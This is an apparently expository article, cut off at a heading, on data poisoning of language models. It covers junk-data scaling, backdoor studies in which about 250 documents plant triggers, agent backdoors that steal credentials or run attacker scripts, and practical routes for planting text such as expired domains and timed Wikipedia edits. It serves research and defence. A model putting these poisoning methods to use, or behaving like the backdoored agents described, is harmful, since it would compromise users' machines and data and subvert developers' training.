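A model that stops training early is still short of the minimum loss, so a small change in its parameters changes the loss in direct proportion, and the exponent a is 1. The same happens if the training text differs from the test text. Neither case gives a fractional value such as 1.4.

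Heavy-tailed data can. In such data, extreme values are rare but too large to ignore, as with personal wealth. A learner that gives extreme values their full weight makes it easy for junk to pull it off course. If it cuts them off at some threshold τ, it loses part of what the rare clean examples could have taught it. Suppose that the error from this lost information shrinks as τ^−β when the threshold rises, while the influence of the junk grows as ε × τ^γ. The best threshold keeps the two about equal, which happens when τ is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)). Both errors are then proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The damage goes with the square of the error, so

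a = 2β / (β + γ).

For example, a is 1.5 when β = 3 and γ = 1. Lighter tails mean a larger β, which moves a back towards 2.

The exponent falls further when clean data is scarce. In a simplified model that Halder and colleagues solved exactly, each parameter learns from its own examples. Plenty of clean examples dilute the junk, but when each parameter has only a handful, a single junk example can badly distort it. For one kind of heavy-tailed data, the exponent a is 1 when clean data is plentiful and 0.5 when it is scarce.

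Nobody sets a threshold like τ when training a language model, but one proposed explanation is that training time has the same effect. A model quickly learns whatever the data strongly determines and learns the rest much more slowly. A longer run lets it learn more of these slow parts from the clean text, but also gives the junk more time to affect them. Measurements on a 168-million-parameter model showed the heavy-tailed structure that this explanation requires. The explanation also depends on the assumption that the training runs lasted about as long as the time at which the two effects balance. It is a reasonable hypothesis, and the power law itself doesn't depend on it.

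The fit also changes with model size and training time. At the end of their planned training, larger models had higher values of a and C. The exponent started near 1 in all the models, then tended to fall during training in the smaller ones and rise in the larger ones.

A larger model could still be less fragile than a small one when there is little junk. In an invented example, a small model has C = 1 and a = 1, and a large one has C = 2 and a = 1.3. Perplexity rises by about 10% in both with 10% junk, but with 1% junk it rises by 1% in the small model and 0.5% in the large one.

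For a developer, the exponent determines what filtering is worth. Cutting the junk to a tenth divides the damage by 10^a. If the junk had raised perplexity by 10%, the results would be:

| Exponent a | Damage divided by | Rise in perplexity after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 32 | 0.32% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% |

Suppose damage is proportional to the fraction of junk in the data raised to the power a. At a = 2, one good round of filtering removes nearly all of the damage, and a second round adds little. At a = 1, damage falls in proportion to the junk. Below 1, the little junk that remains after filtering causes a disproportionate share of the harm.

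This law can't be reliably applied to real figures, such as the 2.14% pollution in mC4's Chinese text, because the junk in these experiments was synthetic and always included the same fixed trigger. A model can learn to associate the trigger with gibberish and keep the gibberish largely separate from the rest of what it learns. Real spam has no such trigger and is often mixed into ordinary prose, so it may do more damage at the same rate. However, most spam is made of real words rather than random characters, which could make it less harmful.

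### Junk posts from social media

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic junk, drawn from a million public posts on Twitter, now X. The study defined junk in two ways. The engagement definition counted a post as junk if it was shorter than 30 tokens and had more than 500 likes, reposts and replies. Control posts were longer than 100 tokens and had no likes, reposts or replies. The quality definition ignored popularity and used a language model to pick out clickbait, conspiracy theories, boasting and similar content. The model's choices agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time.

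The team continued the pretraining of four finished chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 1.22 million tokens of junk, control posts or a mixture. They then gave every model the same short instruction training. On average, the four models scored lower on reasoning and on finding information in long texts after training on junk than after training on control posts. The table shows scores out of 100 for one of them, Meta's Llama 3 8B. "Science" is a set of school science questions that the model answered with written reasoning, and "long text" is a set of search tasks in long documents.

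| Share of junk | Science (engagement) | Long text (engagement) | Science (quality) | Long text (quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

The results for smaller proportions of junk are at least as informative as the drop from 72.1 to 57.2, which drew most of the attention. With 20% junk, the scores barely changed under either definition of junk. When junk was defined by quality, even 80% did almost no harm, and scores fell noticeably only when the mixture was all junk.

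When the model got science questions wrong, it had usually skipped the reasoning and gone straight to an answer, which makes sense after training on very short posts. But the posts' popularity affected scores on these questions more than their length did, though length mattered more for long texts. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the gap between junk and control on the science questions was 16.6 points, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone.

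The damage was hard to repair. The team gave the model trained on the engagement junk up to ten times as much instruction training, and separately tried further pretraining on clean web text. The best results were still 17.3 points below the original model on the science questions and 9 points below on long texts.

The study also tested safety and personality, with less convincing results. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, Llama's risk score rose from 61.4 to 88.8 after the engagement junk. Under the quality definition, it rose to 84.4 after junk and 83.8 after control posts, so almost any tweets would have raised it. The personality results are weak evidence because the scores varied so erratically. The "psychopathy" score on a multiple-choice test rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after the engagement junk, but the control posts alone raised it to 39.7, and a half-and-half mixture produced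 a lower score than the control.

Applying these results to web-scraped data raises a larger problem. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so the junk made up less than a ten-millionth of the model's training data. It had such a large effect because it came at the end and in concentrated form. Spam in a normal pretraining set is spread among far more good text, and the developer's post-training comes afterwards. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to update a finished model on unfiltered social media, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a few per cent of junk in a large pretraining mix.

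### When junk repeats itself

Most of these experiments treat junk as noise or a general drop in quality. But real spam often repeats one message thousands of times, and that repetition can teach a model something specific even if nobody intended it.

The gambling and pornography tokens offer some evidence of what spam does to a model. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain Chinese tokens and to repeat them, which requires only copying. It correctly explained 88% of the normal tokens but only 43.7% of the polluted ones. It repeated 96% of the normal tokens and 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which has an older and cleaner vocabulary, repeated all of them. When GPT-4o failed, it tended to produce other spam phrases.

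The researchers think the model learned these links in pretraining, from spam pages where the phrases appear one after another, and that later training never corrected them because it contained no such phrases. Another possibility is that OpenAI removed most of the spam after building the vocabulary, so the model saw these tokens too rarely to learn to tell them apart. In that case, the spam filled places in the vocabulary with tokens the model could not handle. Under either explanation, spammers with no interest in language models caused a specific and repeatable fault.

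Average measures such as perplexity would hardly register it. Suppose that spam has made a model ten times less likely to produce the right word in one particular context, and that this context comes up once in every million tokens. The average loss rises by

ln 10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000023,

so perplexity goes up by only about 0.00023%, even though every user who asks about that subject may get a wrong answer.

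When spammers all advertise the same product, their contributions don't cancel out as a crowd's errors usually do. Machine translation has a similar effect because everyone who uses the same program gets the same mistakes. Honest reviews may outweigh the spam about a popular product, but Greenlandic has very few writers to counter the bad translations.

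## How many poisoned documents a targeted attack needs

Early research on poisoned pretraining data measured the attacker's task as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. They pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, so the poison came to 100 million tokens per model. They then post-trained every model on clean data, first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

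They tested four attacks, three of which were backdoors:

| Attack | What the poison taught | Effect after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Answer with random characters after a trigger | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Prompt theft | Repeat the preceding text, which may be private, after a trigger | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
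| Jailbreak | Obey harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable loss of safety, though many answers became incoherent |
| Belief manipulation | Prefer one product or assert one false fact, with no trigger | A consistent shift towards the planted answer |

They then lowered the poison rate for the gibberish attack in tenfold steps. The attack still clearly worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. All the models had trained on the same amount of text, so 0.001% was always 1 million tokens. The experiment therefore could not show whether the attack needed a certain rate or a certain number of poisoned tokens.

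### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed as the training set grew. They pretrained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They poisoned each of these eight combinations of model size and training set size with 100, 250 or 500 documents and repeated every run with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

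The attack used the gibberish backdoor from the earlier study. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary text, then contained the trigger followed by random tokens. The team tested each model by having it continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 200, well above the increase of 50 that counted as success.

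| Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate by tokens with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Models of different sizes learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after seeing about the same number of poisoned documents. If the poisoning rate had determined success, the largest model should have been by far the hardest to poison. The runs with half and double the usual data varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model, and this made little difference to the result.

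The threshold for this backdoor is between 100 and 250 documents, or between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens. That fits the results of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, whose gibberish attack failed with about 100,000 tokens and worked with 1 million. The agreement is only rough because their documents were shorter and they tested their models after post-training.

### Switching to German, and fine-tuning

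Gibberish is an unusually crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To avoid the expense of pretraining more large models from scratch, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from copies its developers had saved during training and published. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5% and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Again, this rate depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen.

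The attack also needed more poisoned documents when the researchers packed more of them into each batch. They suspect that the model has to train on poisoned documents in a certain number of separate batches, because training adjusts the parameters only once per batch, but they did not test this directly. When batches consisted entirely of poisoned documents, the attack needed about four batches, or roughly 4,100 documents at 1,024 per batch. An outside attacker's documents would normally be scattered through the training set, so the attack would need fewer of them.

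The amount of earlier clean training had little effect on how much poisoned data the attack needed. Four poisoned batches were enough whether poisoning began after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

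A formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 results shows how weak the effect of dataset size was. For a dataset of n examples containing k poisoned ones,

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k).

Taking logarithms twice gives the poison count needed for a fixed success rate. It grows in proportion to ln ln(n/2), an extremely slow rate. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds

ln(ln 50,000 ÷ ln 500) ÷ ln(1/0.9) ≈ 5

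poisoned examples. Other formulas fit the data about as well, so the exact figure means little, but a hundredfold increase in clean data clearly gave little protection.

The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters, mattered much more. Cutting it to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. So the number needed depends on how the developer trains, even for one behaviour in one model.

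### Behaviours that need more than 250

Other behaviours have needed many more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) poisoned an *agent*, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. When the date given to the agent fell in 2026, it did what the user asked but also sent the user's login credentials to the attacker. Unlike in web scraping, the attacker is the model's publisher, who controls all the fine-tuning data. But the study varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, over 161 training runs, so it is a good test of whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

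The number of poisoned examples mattered, and a reliable backdoor required more than 250. No run with fewer than 750 produced one, and 750 were too few even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000, but near the threshold it depended heavily on chance. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

Clean data still mattered, because the agent learned from it when to behave normally. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 did. Clean text vastly outnumbers poison in web-scale pretraining, so an outside attacker would get this selectivity without extra effort.

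In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned an agent from the start of pretraining. Their backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. All later training was clean.

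The study compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which might occur naturally on the company's computers. The table gives success rates after all post-training, averaged over three seeds.

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
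|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try figures because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This emphasis is reasonable for estimating the total danger, but it makes each encounter sound riskier than it is. The 32-try figures also don't show how widely the prompts differed. If every prompt with the rare string had the same 1.8% chance of success per try, about 44% of them would have produced at least one success in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the successes were concentrated in a small share of the prompts.

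The file path's large advantage over the rare string is harder to interpret. The researchers tested the file path in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural, and the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had last changed. The requests may therefore account for some of the difference.

The wording of the poison made an even larger difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an agent carried out the attack. Others stated the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a fact about how a system worked. With the file-path trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, the prose documents led to 92.7% success in 32 tries, and the imitation conversations to 3.2%. Both kinds made up 0.1% of the tokens. It is therefore hard to judge an attack's strength from the number of poisoned documents without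 also knowing how they were written.

The study set poison by rate, and 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 of its prose documents. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string, in single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model. About 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, gave 1.4% success in 32 tries, while about 50,000 documents gave 0.8%. Adding poisoned documents is unlikely to weaken the attack in general, so this difference is probably due to chance.

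Those 2,500 short documents came to about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that produced a dependable backdoor in the gibberish experiment, yet the agent's backdoor was barely detectable. The agent had to produce an exact command in an unfamiliar setting after extensive clean post-training, which is a much harder test than writing gibberish straight after pretraining. Because all of Hu and colleagues' models saw the same amount of text, the effect of the number of poisoned documents can't be separated from the effect of their share of the training data.

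### Changing a model's preferences without a trigger

Belief manipulation works without a trigger, so an attacker cannot choose a phrase that nobody else uses. Graf and colleagues measured how much poisoned documents praising one company over a rival shifted models of different sizes toward that company. They tested each model before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

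Before instruction tuning, an unpoisoned model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the attacker's company 52.5% of the time, close to an even split. Poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised this by 11.2 percentage points. Poisoning 0.01% raised it by 18.7 points and poisoning 0.1% by 19.0, so the last tenfold increase added only 0.3 points.

These are again rates, but they can be converted to amounts of poison. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same rate the largest model saw twenty times as much poison as the smallest. In each pair of rows below, two models saw similar amounts of poison at rates that differed by a factor of ten.

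| Model size | Poison rate by tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift before instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | +16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |
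| 150 million | 0.1% | 6.0 million | +20.1 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points |

The shifts within each pair are similar, except in the second pair, where they differ by nearly 5 points. The amount of poison therefore predicts the shift much better than the rate does. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment was not designed to test it and the model size changes along with the rate. The amounts are also well above 250 documents. If a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, 520,000 tokens is roughly 10,000 comments.

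After instruction tuning, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by only 2 to 3 points at each of the three rates. The test used three pairs of companies with 20 comparisons for each pair, so it is hard to be confident that such a small shift is real.

A more worrying example comes from medicine, where the false statements were about subjects that honest writers discuss at length. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put AI-generated medical misinformation into The Pile, a public training set that includes many biomedical papers. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, a rate of 0.001%. This took 2,000 articles and led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content.

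Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* quotes the team's estimate that attacking a larger model, a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 to generate. That training set is twenty times as large, and the estimate multiplies the 2,000 articles by twenty, which assumes that the attack requires a fixed poison rate. If a fixed count were enough, as in the backdoor experiments, the original 2,000 articles would still work. Which assumption is right depends on why a fixed count works for backdoors.

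### Competition from honest text

One explanation, which Kearns and Li's argument also suggests, is that poison competes only with honest text on its own subject. Imagine a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data. When it meets a phrase, it gives the attacker's answer with probability

poisoned examples ÷ (poisoned examples + honest examples).

Suppose an attacker plants 250 examples, and the model gives each response as often as it appears in the training data. If the trigger appears nowhere else, the probability that the model gives the attacker's response is 250 ÷ 250, or 100%, and adding another trillion tokens about other subjects doesn't change it. If the attacker instead targets a subject with 200,000 honest mentions, the probability is 250 ÷ 200,250, or about 0.12%. The attacker would need 200,000 false mentions to raise it to 50%, and 400,000 if the training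 set and the number of honest mentions both doubled.

On this account, an attack always needs a certain share of the text on its subject. The 250 documents are then a separate minimum, the repetition a model needs to learn anything from such scattered examples.

Honest text about medical subjects can be plentiful. Kowatek gives an average of well over 200,000 mentions per topic for the 60 medical topics in the vaccine study's wider experiment. In the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. If competition from honest text matters, false claims about an obscure medicine should take far fewer poisoned documents than false claims about blood pressure.

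The experiments firmly show that the amount of unrelated clean text mattered little for the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested, but the reason is still conjecture. They suggest that another factor may be larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples, which would offset the greater dilution. This may well contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the number of poisoned documents needed also stayed nearly constant when they gave the same model far more clean data.

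The competition account could still explain the company preferences, even though the web contains plenty of text about Citroën and Renault. The clean models showed almost no preference between the companies, which suggests that they had learned little about these particular comparisons from honest text, so the planted praise may have had little to compete with directly. A proper test would hold the number of false documents fixed and vary the number of honest ones on the same subject, which none of these studies did.

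Counting matching phrases may also miss some of the competition, because a model can learn something from a document that does not contain it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a method meant to help people detect whether a developer has trained on their dataset. They chose a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and left the pair out of the training data.

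They then calculated how training on the secret would change a model's parameters, and searched for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction. They measured the match by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. This is the same shared push as in the earlier toy example, but across millions of parameters and found by computation instead of by writing about a common subject.

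When this poison made up less than 0.005% of a new model's training data, the model learned part of the secret. The team checked whether the tokens of the secret response were among the 20 to which the model gave the highest probabilities. With a vocabulary of about 49,000 tokens, a given token would be in the top 20 by chance roughly 1 time in 2,500. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the probability of the observed matches arising by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

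That is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but the effect is much weaker than a working backdoor, since a token can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever writing it. The attacker must also know the developer's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and have enough computing power to train a similar model. The poisoned documents look like word salad. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the secret survives post-training.

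### Why the model's English barely changes

The power law for junk in pretraining gives a very different picture of the same 250 documents. Halder and colleagues found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poison rate by tokens. In the largest gibberish experiment, ε was 0.0000016. Taking C as 1 for illustration, the predicted damage is:

| Exponent a | Predicted rise in perplexity on clean text |
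|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13% |
| 1 | 0.00016% |
| 1.5 | 0.0000002% |

With an exponent of 1, a perplexity of 20 would rise to about 20.00003, a change too small to notice. Even a C of 10 would make the increase only ten times larger. But after the trigger, the same model's perplexity rose by more than 200.

This calculation extrapolates the power law far below the poison rates used to fit it, and both C and a vary with model size and training length. It can show that the general damage should be tiny, but it can't predict the exact size. Hu and colleagues tested this more directly. Even at a poison rate of 0.1%, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

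The same formula gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to damage a model generally than to plant a backdoor. If C and a both equal 1, raising perplexity by 1% takes a poison rate of 1%. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 2.6 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, compared with the 250 documents their backdoor needed.

The two results are compatible because perplexity on clean text is an average over ordinary writing, which almost never contains the trigger. More clean data therefore reduces the general damage but barely affects the backdoor.

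### What clean training removes

A backdoor in a base model matters to users only if it survives the rest of training. Souly and colleagues found that their German backdoor faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had only three cases to compare and could not say why.

Clean training also made the backdoor harder to find by accident for a time, which would help an attacker. Just after poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Clean training soon taught the model to ignore these phrases, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

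Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. The team made a small stand-in for safety training from German questions with English answers. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. For the poisoned Pythia model, the full set of 2,000 reduced it to almost zero. The examples contradicted what the poison had taught, without including the trigger. Developers can do this for behaviours they already worry about, but they are unlikely to have examples against every strange behaviour an attacker might choose.

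The results from Zhang, Rando and colleagues partly fit this explanation. Their jailbreak backdoor failed after post-training that included many refusals of harmful requests, while their gibberish backdoor survived post-training unrelated to gibberish. However, the researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn the jailbreak properly, since the trigger often made the answers incoherent.

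The agent backdoor survived a longer training process. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their agents on general tasks and commands, trained them to prefer safe answers, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for completing tasks correctly. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, success in 32 tries was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after safety training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It had been only 30.2% before fine-tuning, because the base model needed this clean training to learn the format in which agents receive requests.

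Company preferences mostly disappeared after instruction tuning, even though the tuning wasn't about cars, aircraft or vaccines. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its preference shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. The agent backdoor, by contrast, was strongest in the largest models.

One possible reason for this difference is that Graf and colleagues tested the base models with questions in the same format as the poison, but tested the tuned models with questions in a chat format. Some of the preference may have remained without showing up in the chat test. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, by contrast, found that planted preferences and false facts did survive post-training. The two teams used different models, post-training data and test questions, and it is unclear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

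### How far the results carry over to commercial models

Critics of the 250-document result reasonably object that gibberish is mostly harmless. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this objection, noting that the experiment did not involve stealing data and used models much smaller than the most advanced ones. It concludes that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach one of those advanced models a complex way to steal data.

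The agent experiments partly answer this objection. Pretraining poison can make a model run a dangerous command, and fine-tuning poison can make one steal credentials. But these attacks took far more documents, about 500,000 in pretraining for the 92.7% success rate and at least 750 examples in fine-tuning, so the low number and the serious harm come from different experiments. The agent's command was also a fixed string. Hu and colleagues did not show that poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to each machine or to write code with subtle flaws.

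The gibberish backdoor took the same number of poisoned documents in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the agent backdoor became stronger as models grew. Nothing in these results suggests that larger base models resist backdoors better. But the largest commercial models are far outside the tested range. In the 5.93-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix, 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. That is about 23 times lower than the lowest rate at which the backdoor worked for Souly and colleagues, 0.00016% in their largest model.

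Commercial developers also train small models for much longer than these experiments did. Llama 3 8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with between 10 and 40 in the gibberish runs. Longer training might give a model more chances to forget the poison. The smallest models in the study by Zhang, Rando and colleagues were trained on about 165 tokens per parameter and still learned the gibberish backdoor at a poison rate of 0.001%. This suggests that the attack can survive somewhat longer training, but most of the range between 165 and 1,900 tokens per parameter remains untested.

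The most serious uncertainty is how training methods affect poisoning. Many developers now add a stage focused on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown. Commercial post-training is also larger and more varied than any version in these studies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers test this directly by planting harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and checking which ones survive to the end.

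All of these experiments also gave the attacker a considerable advantage, because the researchers put the poisoned documents directly into the training set. An outside attacker would have to publish many more documents than the attack needs in the training set, because most web pages are never included.

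## How planted text reaches the training set

The number of documents an outside attacker has to publish depends on the *inclusion probability* p, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the final training set. Getting n documents in takes n/p attempts on average. For 250 documents, that is 500 attempts if p is one half and 250,000 if p is one in a thousand.

An attacker can raise the chance that a planted post reaches the training set by finding out in advance which pages a developer will copy, or can accept a low chance and post on a huge number of pages. Researchers have estimated how well both approaches would work, without poisoning any real dataset.

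### Buying addresses that a dataset still lists

The makers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, to avoid storage costs and copyright problems. Each user downloads the pictures from the original sites, and may receive a different picture from the one the makers saw. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere named the attack that exploits this difference *split-view poisoning*.

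The simplest version uses expired domains. When a site owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list.

The team checked ten datasets in 2022 and found that expired domains hosted between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images. The share was usually larger in older datasets. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for a year. Collecting the images for COYO-700M took nearly a year, and some domains expired before it was released. On its release day, expired domains costing less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its images.

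This attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether anyone still downloaded them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90% of the listed images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. By this strict test, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

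"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested the effect on a model that matches images with text. The researchers trained it on their own copy of LAION-400M after swapping the pictures for some captions, choosing only pictures an attacker could have replaced for $1,000. With 1,000 replaced images per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabelled the chosen picture in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a safety filter flag harmless pictures as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

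The researchers found no sign that anyone had used the method. They looked for domains that had changed owners and then served different images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, only one domain fit this description, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A sample of several thousand domains from LAION-400M contained nothing that looked malicious.

After the team contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added hashes, digital fingerprints that reveal whether an image has changed. Two others already had them. But three large datasets released after the warning came without hashes.

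Text from Common Crawl is safe from this exact attack because Common Crawl distributes the copies its crawler saved, which later changes to a site cannot alter. But the crawler revisits sites, so someone who buys an expired domain can fill it with new text and wait for the next visit. The attacker writes the whole page and no moderator reviews it, although it still has to pass the filters. The $60 estimate is for images, so it is a poor guide to the cost of this attack.

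### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

An attacker may be able to get around Wikipedia's moderators by timing an edit well. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, regularly publishes complete copies of its text, known as dumps. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), in *Wikimedia data for AI*, note that these have been available since at least 2005 and that developers often give English Wikipedia extra weight in training. In *frontrunning poisoning*, an attacker makes a false edit shortly before the dump program copies the article, so the edit stays in the dump even if a volunteer reverses it a few minutes later.

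The attacker has to predict roughly when the program will reach a given article. At the time of the study, dumps of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. The program went through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so public records of one dump helped predict the timing of the next. Most of the study's predictions were within about 30 minutes of its best estimate of the true time. That estimate was uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average, so an attacker could expect to predict the true time to within about an hour.

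The team estimated that 6.5% of bad edits would get through, even though about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. The estimate is lower because some edits would come too late for the dump, and an attacker who edits earlier to avoid this gives volunteers more time to notice. The researchers also cautiously used the earliest plausible copying time for each article to decide whether an edit was too late, and the latest plausible time to decide whether a volunteer would have reversed it.

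Other assumptions favoured the attacker. The team chose the best timing with hindsight and ignored bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They made no edits themselves, so they inferred everything from Wikipedia's records.

Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed. Of 35 other languages, 22 were easier to poison than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3% of edits, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy, and that time varies less from one dump to the next, so the timing is easier to predict.

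At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into an English dump would take

250 ÷ 0.065 ≈ 3,800

edits in about a day. For comparison, Wikipedia editors reversed roughly 10,000 edits a day in January 2024. Volunteers would probably notice such a large increase, and bans would follow. The method is better suited to changing a few articles on an obscure subject. The timing also matters only for edits that somebody would reverse. A false sentence that no editor recognises as false can go in at any time.

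In January 2026, Wikimedia stopped its mid-month dumps and began publishing files from a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The developers cited stability as the reason for preferring the new files and did not mention poisoning. Dumps still start on a known date, the 1st of the month, according to a reply in *SQL metadata files problem*, also on Phabricator.

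The change halves the number of opportunities, but it may not make any single dump harder to poison. The 2022 timings describe the old system and may not apply to the new one. But a developer wrote in the first discussion that there was no plan to stop the old system from producing its file of article text, so the old prediction method may still work for that file.

The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, suggests that Wikipedia's text may reach models more often through larger collections such as Common Crawl than through Wikipedia's own dumps. An edit timed for a dump would have no special advantage in those collections.

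### The chance that a comment gets in

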